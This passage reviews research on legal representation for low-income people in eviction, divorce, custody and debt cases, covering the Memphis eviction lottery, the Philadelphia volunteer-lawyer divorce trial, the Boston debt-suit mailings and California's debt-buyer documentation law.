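The lottery may also have overstated how much lawyers achieve where rent money is available. According to the programme's report, The Works turned away 327 applicants because the rent programme had already approved them. The remaining applicants still had to get the money, so they were the people a lawyer could help most.

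Brodie and Bowman (2023), in *Lawyers Aren’t Rent*, argue that most poor tenants facing eviction need rent money rather than a lawyer, because three quarters of cases are about unpaid rent. The Memphis results partly support this, since the lawyers made far less difference without rent money. But the money may also do little on its own, because a landlord can take a payment and continue the case unless someone makes dropping it a condition. Caspi and Rafkin cite a study of four cities, Collinson, DeFusco and colleagues (2024), *The Effects of Emergency Rental Assistance During the Pandemic*, as evidence that rent assistance alone has only small effects on evictions.

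Combining a lawyer with rent money is expensive, at roughly $6,000 for each judgment avoided. If a lawyer raised a client's chance of a $4,000 payment by about 40 percentage points, the extra rent money came to some $1,700 per client. Adding around $500 for the lawyer and for running the programme brings the total to about $2,200 per client, which is then divided by the 37-point fall in judgments. Most of the $6,000 is rent that landlords would otherwise have had to chase or write off.

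*Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025), the registration of a completed study in Tulsa, describes randomized offers of free lawyers in two ZIP codes with many evictions. The study could show whether lawyers achieve as much in another city. Separating the effects of the lawyer and the money would take a trial that randomized both.

### Could someone other than a lawyer have done it?

If lawyers mainly postponed hearings and secured payments, a cheaper helper might do the same. Greiner raised this with the two economists, and Caspi agreed that partial help with requesting a postponement might be more efficient than full representation. He also thought the lawyers had convinced landlords that the money was really coming, which a tenant might not manage alone.

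One group in the trial might have tested this. Some tenants who lost the first lottery entered a second one for a meeting with an "eviction counsellor". The counsellors were social workers and law students who coached tenants on handling their cases but did not go to court or contact landlords.

The coaching group produced no usable result. Caspi and Rafkin explain in an appendix that counsellors contacted most of these tenants long after their cases had finished, too late for coaching to affect the outcome. They left the group out of their main analysis and published no separate results for it. Their alternative tables add these tenants to the control group, which hardly changes the estimated effect of a lawyer, as one would expect if the coaching had no effect.

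In the interview, Caspi nevertheless suggested that the counselling part of the study showed that help with applications was not enough by itself, but warned against reading too much into it. The appendix doesn't support even this cautious claim. Coaching at the right time might have worked well or not at all, and the Memphis study provides no evidence either way.

### Moving out, and the price of a lawyer

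Court records show whether a landlord won a judgment, but not whether the tenant stayed. Caspi and Rafkin therefore surveyed tenants four to six months after they applied, and 439 people (39 percent of those contacted) replied.

Among these people, having a lawyer reduced formal eviction judgments by 28 percentage points. In the control group, 55 percent had moved, and having a lawyer had no detectable effect on that rate. The estimate was almost exactly zero, but the true effect could plausibly have been as large as 15 points in either direction. Lawyers also had no detectable effect on how often tenants left without a judgment, tried to bargain, or paid the landlord with their own money.

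Lawyers may have spared many tenants a judgment without keeping them in their homes. Or the survey may have missed a real gain because it was too small and because tenants who had won the lottery were more likely to reply, while tenants with judgments were less likely to.

The 28-point gain in Quincy was in homes kept, but the 22.5 points in Memphis are not the share of homes saved. Both trials also measured judgments, and there Caspi and Rafkin put the effect of offering a lawyer at 58 points in Quincy and about 14 in Memphis, but the Quincy lawyers had chosen their cases.

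Of the 439 people who replied to the survey after an eviction filing, 219 had a judgment against them, 71 said the landlord had evicted them without one, and 149 reported neither. About a fifth of those with judgments and a quarter of those evicted without one had stayed in a homeless shelter, compared with 7 percent of those who reported neither. A third of the people with judgments had not moved.

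Tenants valued lawyers much more than one would expect from the court results. From February 2023, after the rent money ended, Caspi and Rafkin asked applicants to choose between a lawyer and cash sums of up to $1,000. Each applicant had a small chance of getting what they chose, so they had reason to answer honestly. The 227 people in the analysis valued a lawyer at $691 on average, about half a month's income. About 42 percent preferred the lawyer to $1,000.

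Careless clicking doesn't explain this high valuation, because the same people valued an iPad at only $108 in the same exercise. Overoptimism explains a little of it, since tenants expected lawyers to cut judgments by about 22 points, compared with the 8-point cut in the trial when tenants got a lawyer but no rent money. After adjusting for inattention and such beliefs, the estimated value was still above $600.

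When researchers asked tenants what a lawyer would do for them, 63 percent chose reducing stress, 56 percent chose negotiating with the landlord, and only 39 percent chose beating the landlord in court. One man who used a wheelchair said he knew a lawyer could not stop his eviction, because the building's new owners had raised the rents. But delaying it gave him time to find an accessible apartment and avoid homelessness, and he said he would have picked the lawyer over $1,000.

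Caspi and Rafkin used these answers to judge whether lawyers were good value without rent money. If the only benefit counted is the earnings that tenants keep by avoiding an eviction judgment, a lawyer is worth about $75, or 30 cents per dollar of public cost. Using the tenants' valuation, the return is $2.70 per dollar. Caspi and Rafkin assumed a cost of about $290 a case. The programme's accounts show spending of about $500 per represented tenant, even without the budget line that includes payments for surveys, and at that cost the $2.70 return falls to about $1.50. The valuation comes from tenants who had just applied for a lawyer, so other tenants may value one less.

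This calculation leaves out landlords' losses and any effect on rents. A trial of 1,140 tenants was too small to change rents. *The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (Abramson 2026) models a whole rental market and concludes that stronger protection against eviction raises rents and worsens housing insecurity, while rent assistance reduces housing insecurity. This conclusion depends on the model, and a trial of this kind cannot test it.

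### Earlier trials in Manhattan, California and Boston

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Frankel and colleagues, 2001) compared tenants offered a lawyer with tenants given no help by the programme. In 1993 and 1994, the researchers recruited some 260 tenants from the line at the Manhattan courthouse and offered lawyers to about half of them. Caspi and Rafkin report, in an appendix on earlier trials, that the offer cut judgments against tenants by 20 percentage points, though the data are consistent with a cut of roughly 8 to 32 points. The result may not apply to tenants who never come to court, since everyone in the trial had already done so. Seron and colleagues also did not publish tables showing that the two groups started out alike.

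Rafkin pointed out in the interview that the Manhattan lawyers could also negotiate for emergency rent money. He and Caspi have since compared the eviction studies and estimate that the availability of rent money explains a little over half of the variation in the studies' results. The estimate is tentative because there are only a handful of studies and they differ in many other ways. New York law, for instance, gives tenants more defences than Tennessee law does. Rent money is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two Massachusetts trials, which took place at about the same time.

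In 2014 and 2015, a California state programme that funds free lawyers in civil cases held a lottery that offered a lawyer to 249 tenants and no help to 134. The evaluators found that courts ordered tenants to return the home to the landlord almost equally often in both groups, but their reports stressed that lawyers had helped tenants avoid eviction.

Caspi and Rafkin doubt that the lottery can support either conclusion. The evaluators dropped 31 tenants who had won the lottery but not used a lawyer, and 10 who had lost it but found a lawyer. Winners who never used their free lawyer may have been in worse trouble than the rest, or may already have settled. Removing such people from the winners but not from the losers means the lottery no longer guarantees that the groups are alike. The two official reports on the programme, from 2017 and 2020, also contradict each other about whether lawyers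 in Los Angeles screened the cases for merit. Neither report gave margins of error, so readers can't tell how large an effect the lottery might have missed.

Greiner and Pattanayak's trial of unemployment appeals in Boston was better run. It detected no difference in win rates between claimants who were offered help from law students and those who were not. Claimants without the offer could look for help elsewhere, and those who received it waited longer for a decision.

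The Memphis lawyers also slowed cases down, and the extra weeks helped their clients, who could stay in their apartments while they waited. The delay gave the man in the wheelchair time to find a new home. People appealing for unemployment benefits may have no income while they wait, so a similar delay could leave them unable to pay the rent.

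## The Philadelphia divorce trial and the evidence in family cases

Court records leave out people who give up on a divorce before filing. Greiner and three colleagues could count these people in their Philadelphia trial because they enrolled everyone before the case began. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest account of the trial.

### The offer of a volunteer lawyer

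Philadelphia VIP, a charity that matches poor clients with volunteer lawyers, was the city's last resort for people seeking a free lawyer for an ordinary divorce. The trial enrolled 311 of its applicants who wanted a divorce and said their spouse had not already sued for one. All had completed a 45- to 60-minute interview, and the staff believed that each had legal grounds. The average applicant was 42 and had married about 12 years earlier. More than half had no earnings, and only 8 percent still lived with their spouse.

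Between January 2011 and July 2013, the researchers randomly assigned 74 people to a search for a volunteer lawyer and 237 to a control group. The control group got a referral to self-help materials and an offer to answer questions, usually by phone. Some could also hire a lawyer at a reduced fee of $500 for a simple divorce. The groups are unequal because Philadelphia VIP could search for lawyers for only 15 percent of its applicants, down from half, after another legal aid office stopped taking simple divorces during the trial. Finding a lawyer usually took one to six months, but 65 of the 74 people got one.

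| | Search for a volunteer lawyer | Self-help referral and phone questions |
|---|---|---|
| Case on file in Philadelphia after 18 months | 54% | 14% |
| Divorced in Philadelphia after three years | 46% | 9% |
| Case on file in any of seven counties after 18 months | 61% | 36% |
| Divorced in any of seven counties after three years | 50% | 25% |

After adjusting for the lottery's changing odds, the researchers estimated that the offer raised the share who divorced in Philadelphia by 40 percentage points, with the true figure probably between 29 and 52. In Proof Over Precedent's *Legal Labyrinths Reveal Divorce Filing Woes* (2025), Greiner said he had never seen so large an effect in a study of legal services.

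The table has its lower rows because two rural counties, Cameron and Potter, handled uncontested divorces by mail for about $85. Philadelphians were supposed to file in their own county, but the researchers found 56 of their participants' cases in those two counties, 51 of them from the control group. They also searched the four counties next to Philadelphia and found one case. With all seven counties included, the offer raised the share who divorced by 29 percentage points (probably between 18 and 41). This is the fairer figure for someone who only wanted to end a marriage, because it counts divorces wherever they were filed among those counties.

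The effect of having a lawyer was harder to estimate. Court files showed whether someone in the control group had a lawyer only if there was a case, so nobody knew how many had hired one and never filed. Ferriss built a statistical model to fill this gap. Among people who had a lawyer because of the offer, Ferriss estimated that having one raised the divorce rate by about 87 percentage points in Philadelphia and 64 across the seven counties. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 27 to 90.

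The 87 depends on the share of the control group that had lawyers. The researchers put it at roughly 37 percent, which must be partly a guess, because only 36 percent had a case on file anywhere and some of those had no lawyer. Dividing the 40-point effect of the offer by the difference between the two groups' shares with a lawyer (88 percent minus 37) gives 79 points. If nobody in the control group had found a lawyer, the result would be 46. The effect was very large on any assumption, but the claim that a lawyer took people from almost no chance of a Philadelphia divorce to near certainty is less certain.

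The results for the control group also limit what the self-help referral can have achieved. Only 12 of the 237 people got divorced within three years without a lawyer and without their spouse starting the case, and only one of those 12 did so in Philadelphia. The manual and the phone advice can therefore have helped at most one person in this group get a divorce on their own in the Philadelphia court. The results of the eviction trials set no similar limit on what their clinics achieved.

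### Why a simple case defeated people

These cases were legally simple. Everyone who divorced did so on no-fault grounds, either because both spouses agreed or because they had lived apart for two years. Of the 45 people in the offer group who had a case on file, only three had a spouse with a lawyer, and the files record one live hearing. In 30 of the group's 37 divorces, the order ended the marriage and did nothing else. The volunteer lawyers mostly filled in forms, made sure the spouse received them and kept the case moving.

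A person without a lawyer might begin at the courthouse self-help centre, which did not help with simple divorces. Staff sent people to a law library, three blocks away at first and ten blocks after the court moved, for a 166-page manual that was free online and cost $16.20 on paper. Neither the clerks nor the librarians would say which forms someone needed, since that might count as legal advice. For a couple who agreed to divorce, the process went roughly like this:

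1. The person filled in a complaint, for which the instructions alone took ten pages, and several notices to go with it. The filing fee was about $329. Someone without a lawyer needed photo identification and proof of low income to avoid it, while a volunteer lawyer could simply certify that the client could not pay.
2. The person made two photocopies and took everything to an office that closed at 4 p.m. and did not open at weekends. The court also accepted filings by post, but the manual wrongly ruled this out.
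3. The spouse had to receive the papers within 30 days. If the spouse would not sign for them, the person had to use certified mail or find someone outside the family to deliver them by hand.
4. After 90 days both spouses could sign consent forms, which they had to file within another 30 days or sign again.
5. The person sent the spouse a "Notice of Intent to File Praecipe to Transmit Record", which meant that the case was ready for a final order, and waited 20 more days unless the spouse had waived the wait.
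6. The person filed the last papers, including an unsigned divorce decree for the judge. For much of the trial the file then sat for ten days in case the spouse objected.

Sending an original where the court wanted a copy could delay the case, and a serious mistake could mean repeating the 20-day notice. If a required paper never arrived, the case stalled, and the court neither dismissed it nor sent a reminder.

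The manual's strangest instructions concerned the decree. It said that the form had to carry the court's red seal, so only the court could supply it, and that the names had to be added with a typewriter, without corrections. The court told the researchers that it accepted plain printed decrees and routinely fixed errors itself, but a Philadelphia VIP lawyer believed in 2018 that it enforced the rule. Either way, someone following the manual would have thought they needed a typewriter. Philadelphia VIP had put a version for colour printers on its website, but it was one of 63 divorce forms there.

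Yet most people who filed did finish. Degnan and colleagues put the share at over 80 percent, roughly the same in both groups, although their main results imply 82 percent for the offer group and 70 percent for the control group. Most of the overall difference between the groups arose earlier, because so few people in the control group filed at all. The waiting periods and the typewriter come after filing, so they can explain the low filing rate only if people read about them beforehand and gave up.

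The researchers recognise this problem. They suspect that the process looked overwhelming at first glance and forced people with little attention to spare to dwell on a painful subject. They compare this with the shame that keeps people from answering debt suits. They did not interview the people who never filed, so this remains a guess.

Other evidence shows that small practical obstacles can change what people do. In a 1960s experiment that the researchers cite, 3 percent of people taught about tetanus got vaccinated, compared with 28 percent of those who were also given a map to the clinic. *Longer trips to court cause evictions* (2023) reports that the location of a courthouse can affect the results of individual cases. According to Harvard Law School, law students had a lot of trouble when Greiner asked them to go through the Philadelphia process as an exercise, using the internet only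 at a library.

Some people were also confused about whether a divorce case already existed. The researchers separately enrolled 60 people who wanted a divorce and said their spouse had already sued for one. Court staff found an earlier case for only 28 of them. A few of the other 32 may have reported a case because they hoped it would improve their chances of getting a lawyer, but probably not all of them did.

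The mail-order divorces suggest that professionals avoided the Philadelphia court too. Cameron and Potter counties would not waive the fee for outsiders, and if the spouse objected, the court would dismiss the case and keep the fee. No more than 14 people in the control group filed outside Philadelphia on their own, so lawyers or spouses must have started most of the group's other cases outside the city.

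### Does the gap measure how usable a court is?

*Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021), the journal version of the study, uses the trial to measure how accessible the court is. The researchers argue that in an accessible court, someone with a simple legal matter should get about the same result with or without a lawyer, so a large gap means the court is hard to use. Their benchmark is the result a competent lawyer would get, because there is no independent way to find the "right" one. They prefer this method to counting the people without lawyers who come to court, because that count omits everyone who never got in.

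A lottery decided who got the search for a lawyer, so differences in motivation can't explain the gap as they might in an ordinary comparison. Nor can the presence of people who had changed their minds or, as the court later reported of some, had already divorced. Motivation still affects how widely the result applies. Everyone in the trial had ended up at a provider of last resort, and people who could manage the forms alone had less reason to go there, so the gap is probably smaller among all Philadelphians who want a divorce. A lawyer also relieves the client of having to remember the next step, which would help even in a court with short forms.

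The lottery also spread cooperative and difficult spouses across both groups. If anything, the spouses' conduct narrowed the measured gap, because the researchers counted a divorce as a success even when the spouse had filed for it, which helped the control group. But a lawyer may be better at persuading a reluctant spouse to sign, and any part of the gap that comes from this has little to do with the court.

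The eviction trials are a harder test. The Massachusetts Housing Court was easy to use by this measure, because the offer of a full lawyer made no detectable difference there, yet two thirds of the tenants lost their homes. In Memphis, lawyers made far less difference once the rent money ran out, although nobody had made the court easier to use. A small gap between people with and without lawyers may mean only that the lawyers lacked the means to help.

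The measure works better for an uncontested divorce, where everyone agrees on what counts as success and the lawyers did little except paperwork. In that setting, a gap of 29 to 40 points is strong evidence that the procedure was the obstacle. To learn which part of the procedure mattered most, researchers would have to randomize the forms or the instructions themselves. The measure also gives no threshold for an unacceptable gap, as the researchers admit, though they think Philadelphia's was too large by any standard.

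The researchers conclude that the court should simplify its process, since there will never be enough free lawyers. Several economists who heard the findings objected that a lower divorce rate might be better for society. The researchers replied that the legislature had already decided who may divorce, and that the procedural obstacles stop only people who can't pay someone to deal with them.

### Custody, support and protection orders

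The Philadelphia trial provides no evidence about disputes over children, support payments or protection from abuse, because the court handles those in separate proceedings. It also did not test a staffed self-help centre for divorce, since Philadelphia did not have one. Someone to answer questions face to face might have achieved much more than a manual and a phone number. Sommers, one of the researchers, said on the podcast that what seemed to be missing was a human expert to guide people.

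The evidence on custody is weaker. *Evaluation of the Sargent Shriver Civil Counsel Act (AB590) Custody Pilot Projects* (Jarvis, Zil and colleagues, 2017) reviewed earlier comparisons and found that none used random assignment. One, by Maccoby and Mnookin (1992), found that parents shared legal custody more often when both had lawyers than when only one did. When only one parent had a lawyer, that parent was more likely to win custody. But parents who can pay for a lawyer often have more money and steadier housing, which may also influence a judge.

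Jarvis and colleagues evaluated custody projects in Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The projects belonged to the same California programme as the eviction lottery of 2014 and 2015, but they did not use a lottery. They served low-income parents who had no lawyer, generally in cases where the other parent had one and someone was seeking sole custody. The most striking results come from San Diego, where the evaluators compared the court files of parents who had full representation with those of a comparison group.

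| San Diego custody cases | Full representation | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 54% | 30% |
| Ended without any hearing | 16% | 2% |
| Needed a hearing to resolve the dispute | 40% | 63% |
| A parent asked to change the order within two years | 11% | 32% |

Besides lawyers, San Diego offered these parents settlement conferences led by a judge, which the lawyers attended. The conferences fully resolved 34 percent of the represented cases. Ordinary mediation, which lawyers did not attend, resolved 4 percent. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily separate the effects of the lawyers from those of the conferences. The two groups of parents may also have differed in ways that the files do not record. The results are a good reason to run a trial, but they do not reliably show how much difference a lawyer makes.

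Kernic (2015), in *Final Report of the Impact of Legal Representation on Child Custody Decisions*, studied divorcing parents in King County, Washington, between 2000 and 2010 where police or court records showed violence between the partners. When the victim had a lawyer, the court was 85 percent more likely to deny the abusive parent visits with the child. The lawyers could have caused this difference, especially legal aid lawyers who specialised in such cases. But Kernic did not assign lawyers at random, and victims with the strongest evidence or in the most danger could have been more likely to get one, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

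In *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), a case about a father jailed for not paying child support, the US Supreme Court held that a state need not always provide a lawyer if it has other safeguards, such as a form that asks about the parent's finances. The Philadelphia result is a reason not to assume that self-help can replace a lawyer, but it is only indirect evidence about such forms. Filling in one form about income for a hearing that is already scheduled is much easier than starting and finishing a divorce alone.

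In a contested custody case, by contrast, the other parent opposes the request, so a parent who completes the paperwork still has to argue the case. Judges decide based on the best interests of the child, which depend on facts about the family that court files seldom record well, and either parent can reopen the case until the child turns 18. Help with forms could get a parent into court, as the Philadelphia lawyers did for their clients, but that parent might still have to negotiate against a lawyer alone.

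Success is also harder to define in custody cases than in the Philadelphia trial, where every divorce gave the applicant what they had asked for. A lawyer who wins custody for one parent takes it from the other, and the result may be better or worse for the child. The San Diego evaluators counted settlements and orders that lasted. These are easier to defend as measures of success than wins, but an order can also last because the losing parent can't afford to challenge it.

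## Letters, forms and rule changes in debt cases

Unlike parents in a custody dispute, who usually take part in the case, most people sued over a debt never respond, so free help at the courthouse can't reach them. At the Boston Municipal Court, a charity, the Volunteer Lawyers Project, kept a table outside the courtrooms where judges heard debt cases. Its lawyers for the day gave advice, drafted documents, negotiated with creditors and sometimes argued motions. They outnumbered their clients three to one because the defendants were staying at home, according to *Drawn to Action* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice.

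The charity took the problem to Greiner, who ran a randomized trial with Andrea Matthews. The trial compared a mailed packet with no packet, so it measured the effect of partial help itself, which the eviction trials could not do. People in the control group could presumably still use the lawyers' table if they came to court.

### The Boston mailings

For each lawsuit, the researchers knew only the names of the two sides and the creditor's lawyer, the defendant's address, and the date and place of the hearing. Without phone numbers, they could not send text messages like those the Los Angeles court is testing alongside its redesigned eviction notices. They mailed packets instead, so defendants had to open the packet, read it, fill in a form and mail the form back.

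In interviews, most defendants who had stayed away from court were overwhelmed, misinformed or confused. Greiner and Matthews suspected that people stayed home more because they felt helpless than because they had weighed the costs and benefits. The first page of their letter therefore put encouragement ahead of legal reasons, with lines such as "Don't get tricked" and "You can do this!" It also had cartoons of a figure named Blob, which the artist gave no sex or race so that any reader could identify with it.

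One group of defendants got a basic packet with the letter, three copies of a tick-box answer form, envelopes addressed to the court and the creditor's lawyer, a map to the courthouse, and a sticky note for the calendar that read "Go to Court Today!" A second group got the same packet with stamps on the two envelopes, and a postcard a day earlier telling them to look out for it. The control group got nothing.

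Greiner and Matthews (2015), in *The Problem of Default, Part I*, found that both mailings roughly doubled the rates at which defendants filed an answer and attended the first hearing. They found no difference in effect between the two mailings, which differed only by a postcard and two stamps. The trial therefore gives little evidence about which parts of the packet mattered. For instance, it can't show whether the cartoons helped, because both mailings included them.

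The trial is good evidence that the mailings brought people into their cases, but it is much harder to say how many, because the researchers' abstract and The Practice's account both give only a ratio, without the rates behind it. In California, about 8 percent of people sued for debt respond. If a letter doubled that to 16 percent, 84 out of 100 would still not respond. The Boston rate was probably low too, given that defendants had left the volunteer lawyers with so little to do.

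Answering a lawsuit also doesn't guarantee a better result, and neither account reports whether people who got a packet lost less often or ended up owing less.

### Other letters and other courts

In 2017 Greiner's research group, the Access to Justice Lab, was moving on to a larger trial with more legal aid providers and more courts. Some defendants would get a letter with cartoons, others a text-only letter, and others a letter in three languages besides English. In small claims cases, the researchers would also vary whether they sent the letter as soon as the court set a date or closer to the hearing. In ordinary civil cases, where defendants must file an answer to get a court date, some would get an extra reminder to attend. In the design that The Practice describes, every defendant gets a letter, so the trial could show which letter worked best but could not repeat the comparison with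 no letter.

In Texas justice courts, the local courts that hear most of the state's debt suits, 62 percent of debt judgments between 2017 and 2021 were default judgments. In 2020 the state's judicial policy body called for a plain-language packet that courts could send to defendants. Gordley, Stafford and colleagues (2023) designed one for Texas Appleseed, an advocacy group, and tested it on 30 people who imagined that a creditor had sued them.

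The participants first read standard court papers, which left them anxious and unsure how or when to answer. After reading the packet, they understood the lawsuit better, could complete the answer form, and said they were more likely to respond. Some still didn't know which date counted as the day they had received the papers, and others were unsure whether they could raise a defence if they owed part of the money. The designers rewrote the part about defences because people who think they can contest a suit only if they owe nothing have little reason to answer.

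This test was a good way to find confusing passages, but it can't predict how many real defendants would respond. The participants had no creditor pursuing them, got a $75 gift card for finishing, and were unusually well educated, with 87 percent holding at least a bachelor's degree.

In June 2024 a justice court in Harris County, which includes Houston, began sending defendants a notice that explained default judgments and their consequences. A QR code on the notice linked to an answer form and information about debtors' rights. The judge and two partner organisations were to present the pilot's effect on answers and case outcomes at the Poverty Law Conference (2025). The announcement gives no figures and doesn't mention random assignment. Without random assignment, the court would have to compare its results with those of earlier cases or another court, where the mix of debts might differ.

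Responding to the Texas notice also takes more steps than responding to the Boston packet, which included a paper form and two addressed envelopes. A Harris County defendant has to scan a code, open the form and work out how to get it to the court. If few people answer, the extra steps may be the reason.

### Taking part and winning

People who contest a debt suit have good reason to expect to do well, because the creditor has to prove the debt and a company that buys old debts often has little proof. Holland's *Junk Justice* (2014) reports that debt buyers pay about four cents on the dollar for overdue accounts, often with only a spreadsheet to document them. In an earlier New York study he cites, debt buyers supplied proof in only 5.5 percent of the cases where someone asked for it. A Brooklyn judge told a newspaper that plaintiffs could not prove the debt in roughly 90 percent of the credit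 card suits he saw. The Practice's article concludes that defendants who simply show up have a very good chance of winning.

Holland's own figures are less encouraging. He and his students randomly sampled 4,400 lawsuits that eleven debt buyers filed in Maryland in 2009 and 2010. In 2,947 of them, the defendant had received the papers and the case had ended by March 2012. Defendants there contest a case by filing a short form called a notice of intention to defend.

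| Maryland debt buyer cases | No response (2,498 people) | Responded without a lawyer (397) | Had a lawyer (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money judgment for the debt buyer | 73% | 47% | 15% |
| Awarded, as a share of all the money claimed | 82% | 62% | 21% |
| Case dismissed, including by agreement | 27% | 52% | 71% |
| Trials won and lost by the defendant | 2 won, 2 lost | 3 won, 7 lost | 7 won, 0 lost |

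People who responded without a lawyer did much better than those who didn't respond, but almost half still lost. Of the 186 who had a judgment against them, only seven lost at a trial. In 118 cases the court recorded a default judgment or a judgment on the creditor's sworn papers. Maryland courts normally give a judgment on sworn papers only when the defendant hasn't filed a notice, but Holland thinks clerks were using that label for people who filed one and then missed the trial. So most of those who lost had probably started to contest the case and not come back. The reminder that Greiner's group planned to test for the first hearing was meant to reduce such absences.

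The other 61 agreed to a judgment, and 43 of them agreed to pay everything the debt buyer had asked for. This may be partly because Maryland courts held conferences with no judge in the room. A newspaper account that Holland quotes describes creditors' lawyers calling people up one at a time and settling payment plans on the spot. These defendants were in much the same position as the tenant who kept her photographs in her bag during a hallway negotiation.

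The 26-point gap between people who responded and people who didn't is not a reliable estimate of how much responding helps. Someone who has already paid the debt, or whom the company has confused with another person, has the best reason to file a notice and the best chance of a dismissal. Someone who knows the claim is correct may decide not to bother. People who file are probably also more organised and more confident with paperwork. Filing may still have made most of the difference for them, because a good defence doesn't help if nobody raises it. But people who file only because they received a letter may have weaker defences.

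The lawyers' results are even harder to interpret. There were only 52 such cases, and in five of them the client had gone bankrupt, so the lawyer may have been handling the bankruptcy rather than the lawsuit. Some lawyers seem to have joined after the client had already lost, which would make lawyers look worse. Lawyers also tend to pick promising cases, which would make them look better. Holland also reports that debt buyers won judgments in 12 of 80 cases that volunteer lawyers defended in Maryland, again 15 percent, but that project had no control group either.

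Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of what a letter might achieve. Suppose 8 to 15 of every 100 defendants respond, and a letter doubles that number, as in Boston. If the extra people gain as much as the Maryland figures suggest, there would be two to four fewer judgments for every 100 letters. If a lawyer also represented each of them and did as well as the Maryland lawyers, there would be five to nine fewer. Both estimates are probably too high, because the Maryland gaps partly reflect who chose to respond and who found a lawyer.

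A small effect could still justify the cost of mailing the letters. The average judgment in Holland's sample, with interest and fees, was about $3,300. Avoiding two to four judgments per hundred letters would save defendants roughly $70 to $130 per letter, far more than a packet is likely to cost. This assumes that a defendant who avoids a judgment also avoids the debt, which often isn't true. Some of the Maryland dismissals were settlements, and in a study of 507 Dallas cases that Holland summarises, half ended in dismissals that left the creditor free to sue again.

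The kind of help matters too. Holland also summarises a study of 645 Indiana cases, in which most of the people who responded did not use the format the court's rules required. The tick-box form in the Boston packet would have solved that problem but would not have prepared anyone for a settlement conference.

### Plans for a trial of lawyers and self-help kits

Only a trial could show how much of the lawyers' advantage is due to the lawyers themselves. *Improving the Lives of Individuals in Financial Distress* (Lupica, Jimenez and colleagues, 2013) describes a planned trial for people whom creditors had sued over credit card debts. The researchers would randomize offers of a lawyer and, separately, incentives to take financial counselling, then follow people's finances as well as their court cases. The trial would have shown whether this help improved people's finances. Court files cannot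 show that, since a person may win a lawsuit and still be unable to pay other creditors. The researchers expected to finish collecting data by 2019.

By 2015, Greiner and colleagues were planning to compare a lawyer with a new kind of self-help kit, designed to deal with shame as well as ignorance of the law. Before an unpleasant task, such as calling a debt collector, readers would describe a favour they had done for someone. This exercise was based on psychological research suggesting that people respond better to a difficult message after recalling their own kindness. The kit also had blank lines for the time and place of a hearing.

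The project moved slowly. UConn Today's *Project Designed to Help Debtors Fight Back in Court* (2017) describes separate kits for credit card, medical and student loan debts, which law students wrote after conducting interviews and watching hours of court hearings. Connecticut Legal Services was then about to begin the randomized trial, according to Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Dalie Jimenez and Others Developing Self-Help Kits for Consumers with Debt Problems*. Neither account reports results.

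A trial that gives a kit to everyone who doesn't get a lawyer can't show whether the kit does any good. The Quincy trial had the same limitation with its limited help. In the Center for Court Innovation's *Seeking Evidence* (2016), a podcast interview, Greiner described both a comparison of lawyers with kits and a comparison of self-help materials with no further help. He also acknowledged that even the best possible materials might not be enough in so complex a system.

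### California's fee for answering

Defendants in California have to pay at least $225 to contest a debt suit, whatever the size of the debt. They can apply for a waiver, but Johnson Raba and Jiménez describe the procedure as complex and open only to the very poorest. *Pay to Plead*, their study of 2.2 million California court records, found that 90 percent of the cases ended without the defendant taking part, according to the abstract in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Raba and Jimenez's important study*.

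The fee could make it sensible not to answer. If answering lowered the chance of a judgment by 26 percentage points, as the raw Maryland figures suggest, it would be worth about $260 on average to someone sued for $1,000. After the fee, they would gain about $35, and they would have to fill in court forms and probably lose a day's pay. In Maryland, 27 percent of the suits were for less than $1,000. Someone who ignores such a suit in California may understand the situation well, and a more encouraging letter would not change what they stand to gain by answering.

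There is no direct proof that the fee causes the low response rate. The best comparison is in *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), which reports that 16 percent of defendants respond in Connecticut, where there is no fee, and 8 percent in California. Other differences between the two states could explain some or all of that gap. For instance, debt collectors in California use lawyers, so even very small claims generally go to the regular civil courts instead of small claims court, according to *One-Sided Litigation*, a report by Princeton University's Debt Collection Lab. In the regular courts, defendants face more complicated procedures as well as a fee.

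The comparison also depends on which defendants researchers count. In Maryland, 15 percent of people who had received the papers responded, compared with 10 percent of everyone the debt buyers had sued.

People sued by debt buyers in California responded to 7.7 percent of claims under $10,000 and 11.5 percent of claims between $10,000 and $25,000. The filing fee may discourage people from contesting small claims, or people may take large claims more seriously. A court could find out by waiving the fee for a random half of defendants. Until then, nobody can be confident that a packet like the one in Boston would double responses in California, where people would still have to pay $225 after filling in the form.

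### Making creditors document the debt

California has also tried to protect defendants without asking them to do anything. Under a law that took effect in 2014 and covers debts sold since then, a debt buyer that sues must attach a contract or another document showing that the person took on the debt, and must state who has owned it. If the defendant doesn't answer, the buyer must give the court business records and a sworn declaration that they are authentic before it can win. A judge, not a clerk, then reviews the request for judgment.

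The number of debt suits and the rate of automatic judgments both fell after state and federal reforms in the early 2010s, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms’ Impact* (2023). Because a recovering economy or other changes could also have caused these declines, Aneja and colleagues compared how case outcomes changed for debt buyers, which the 2014 law covered, and for banks and other lenders that sue over their own loans, which it did not. They used more than 1.6 million cases filed in 16 counties between 2011 and 2020. Most outcomes for the two groups had moved together before 2014, which supports the comparison.

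They found that the law did not reduce the number of suits that debt buyers filed, so the decline that Pew describes probably had other causes. It also did not make defendants more likely to respond. But the default judgment rate in debt buyers' cases fell by about 7 percentage points relative to lenders' cases, and the average rate was 49 percent. Judgments also took about ten weeks longer.

That is a larger effect than the two to four judgments per 100 that a letter might prevent, and it reached people who never opened their post. The drop in default judgments began about a year after the law took effect, but it lasted only about three and a half years and was gone by 2019. The delay was gone too by 2020.

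Judgments may have returned to their old level because debt buyers learned to keep the right documents, in which case the law was still protecting people from claims without any paperwork, or because courts were not checking properly. Aneja and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer research group, which examined cases from the ten largest counties. It found that 61 percent of suits lacked the minimum documents, and that courts had granted nearly a quarter of the default judgments without them. In 2018 the state's courts had introduced a form on which the creditor's side confirms that it has met the requirements, but not under penalty of perjury. The evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations, which call for different remedies.

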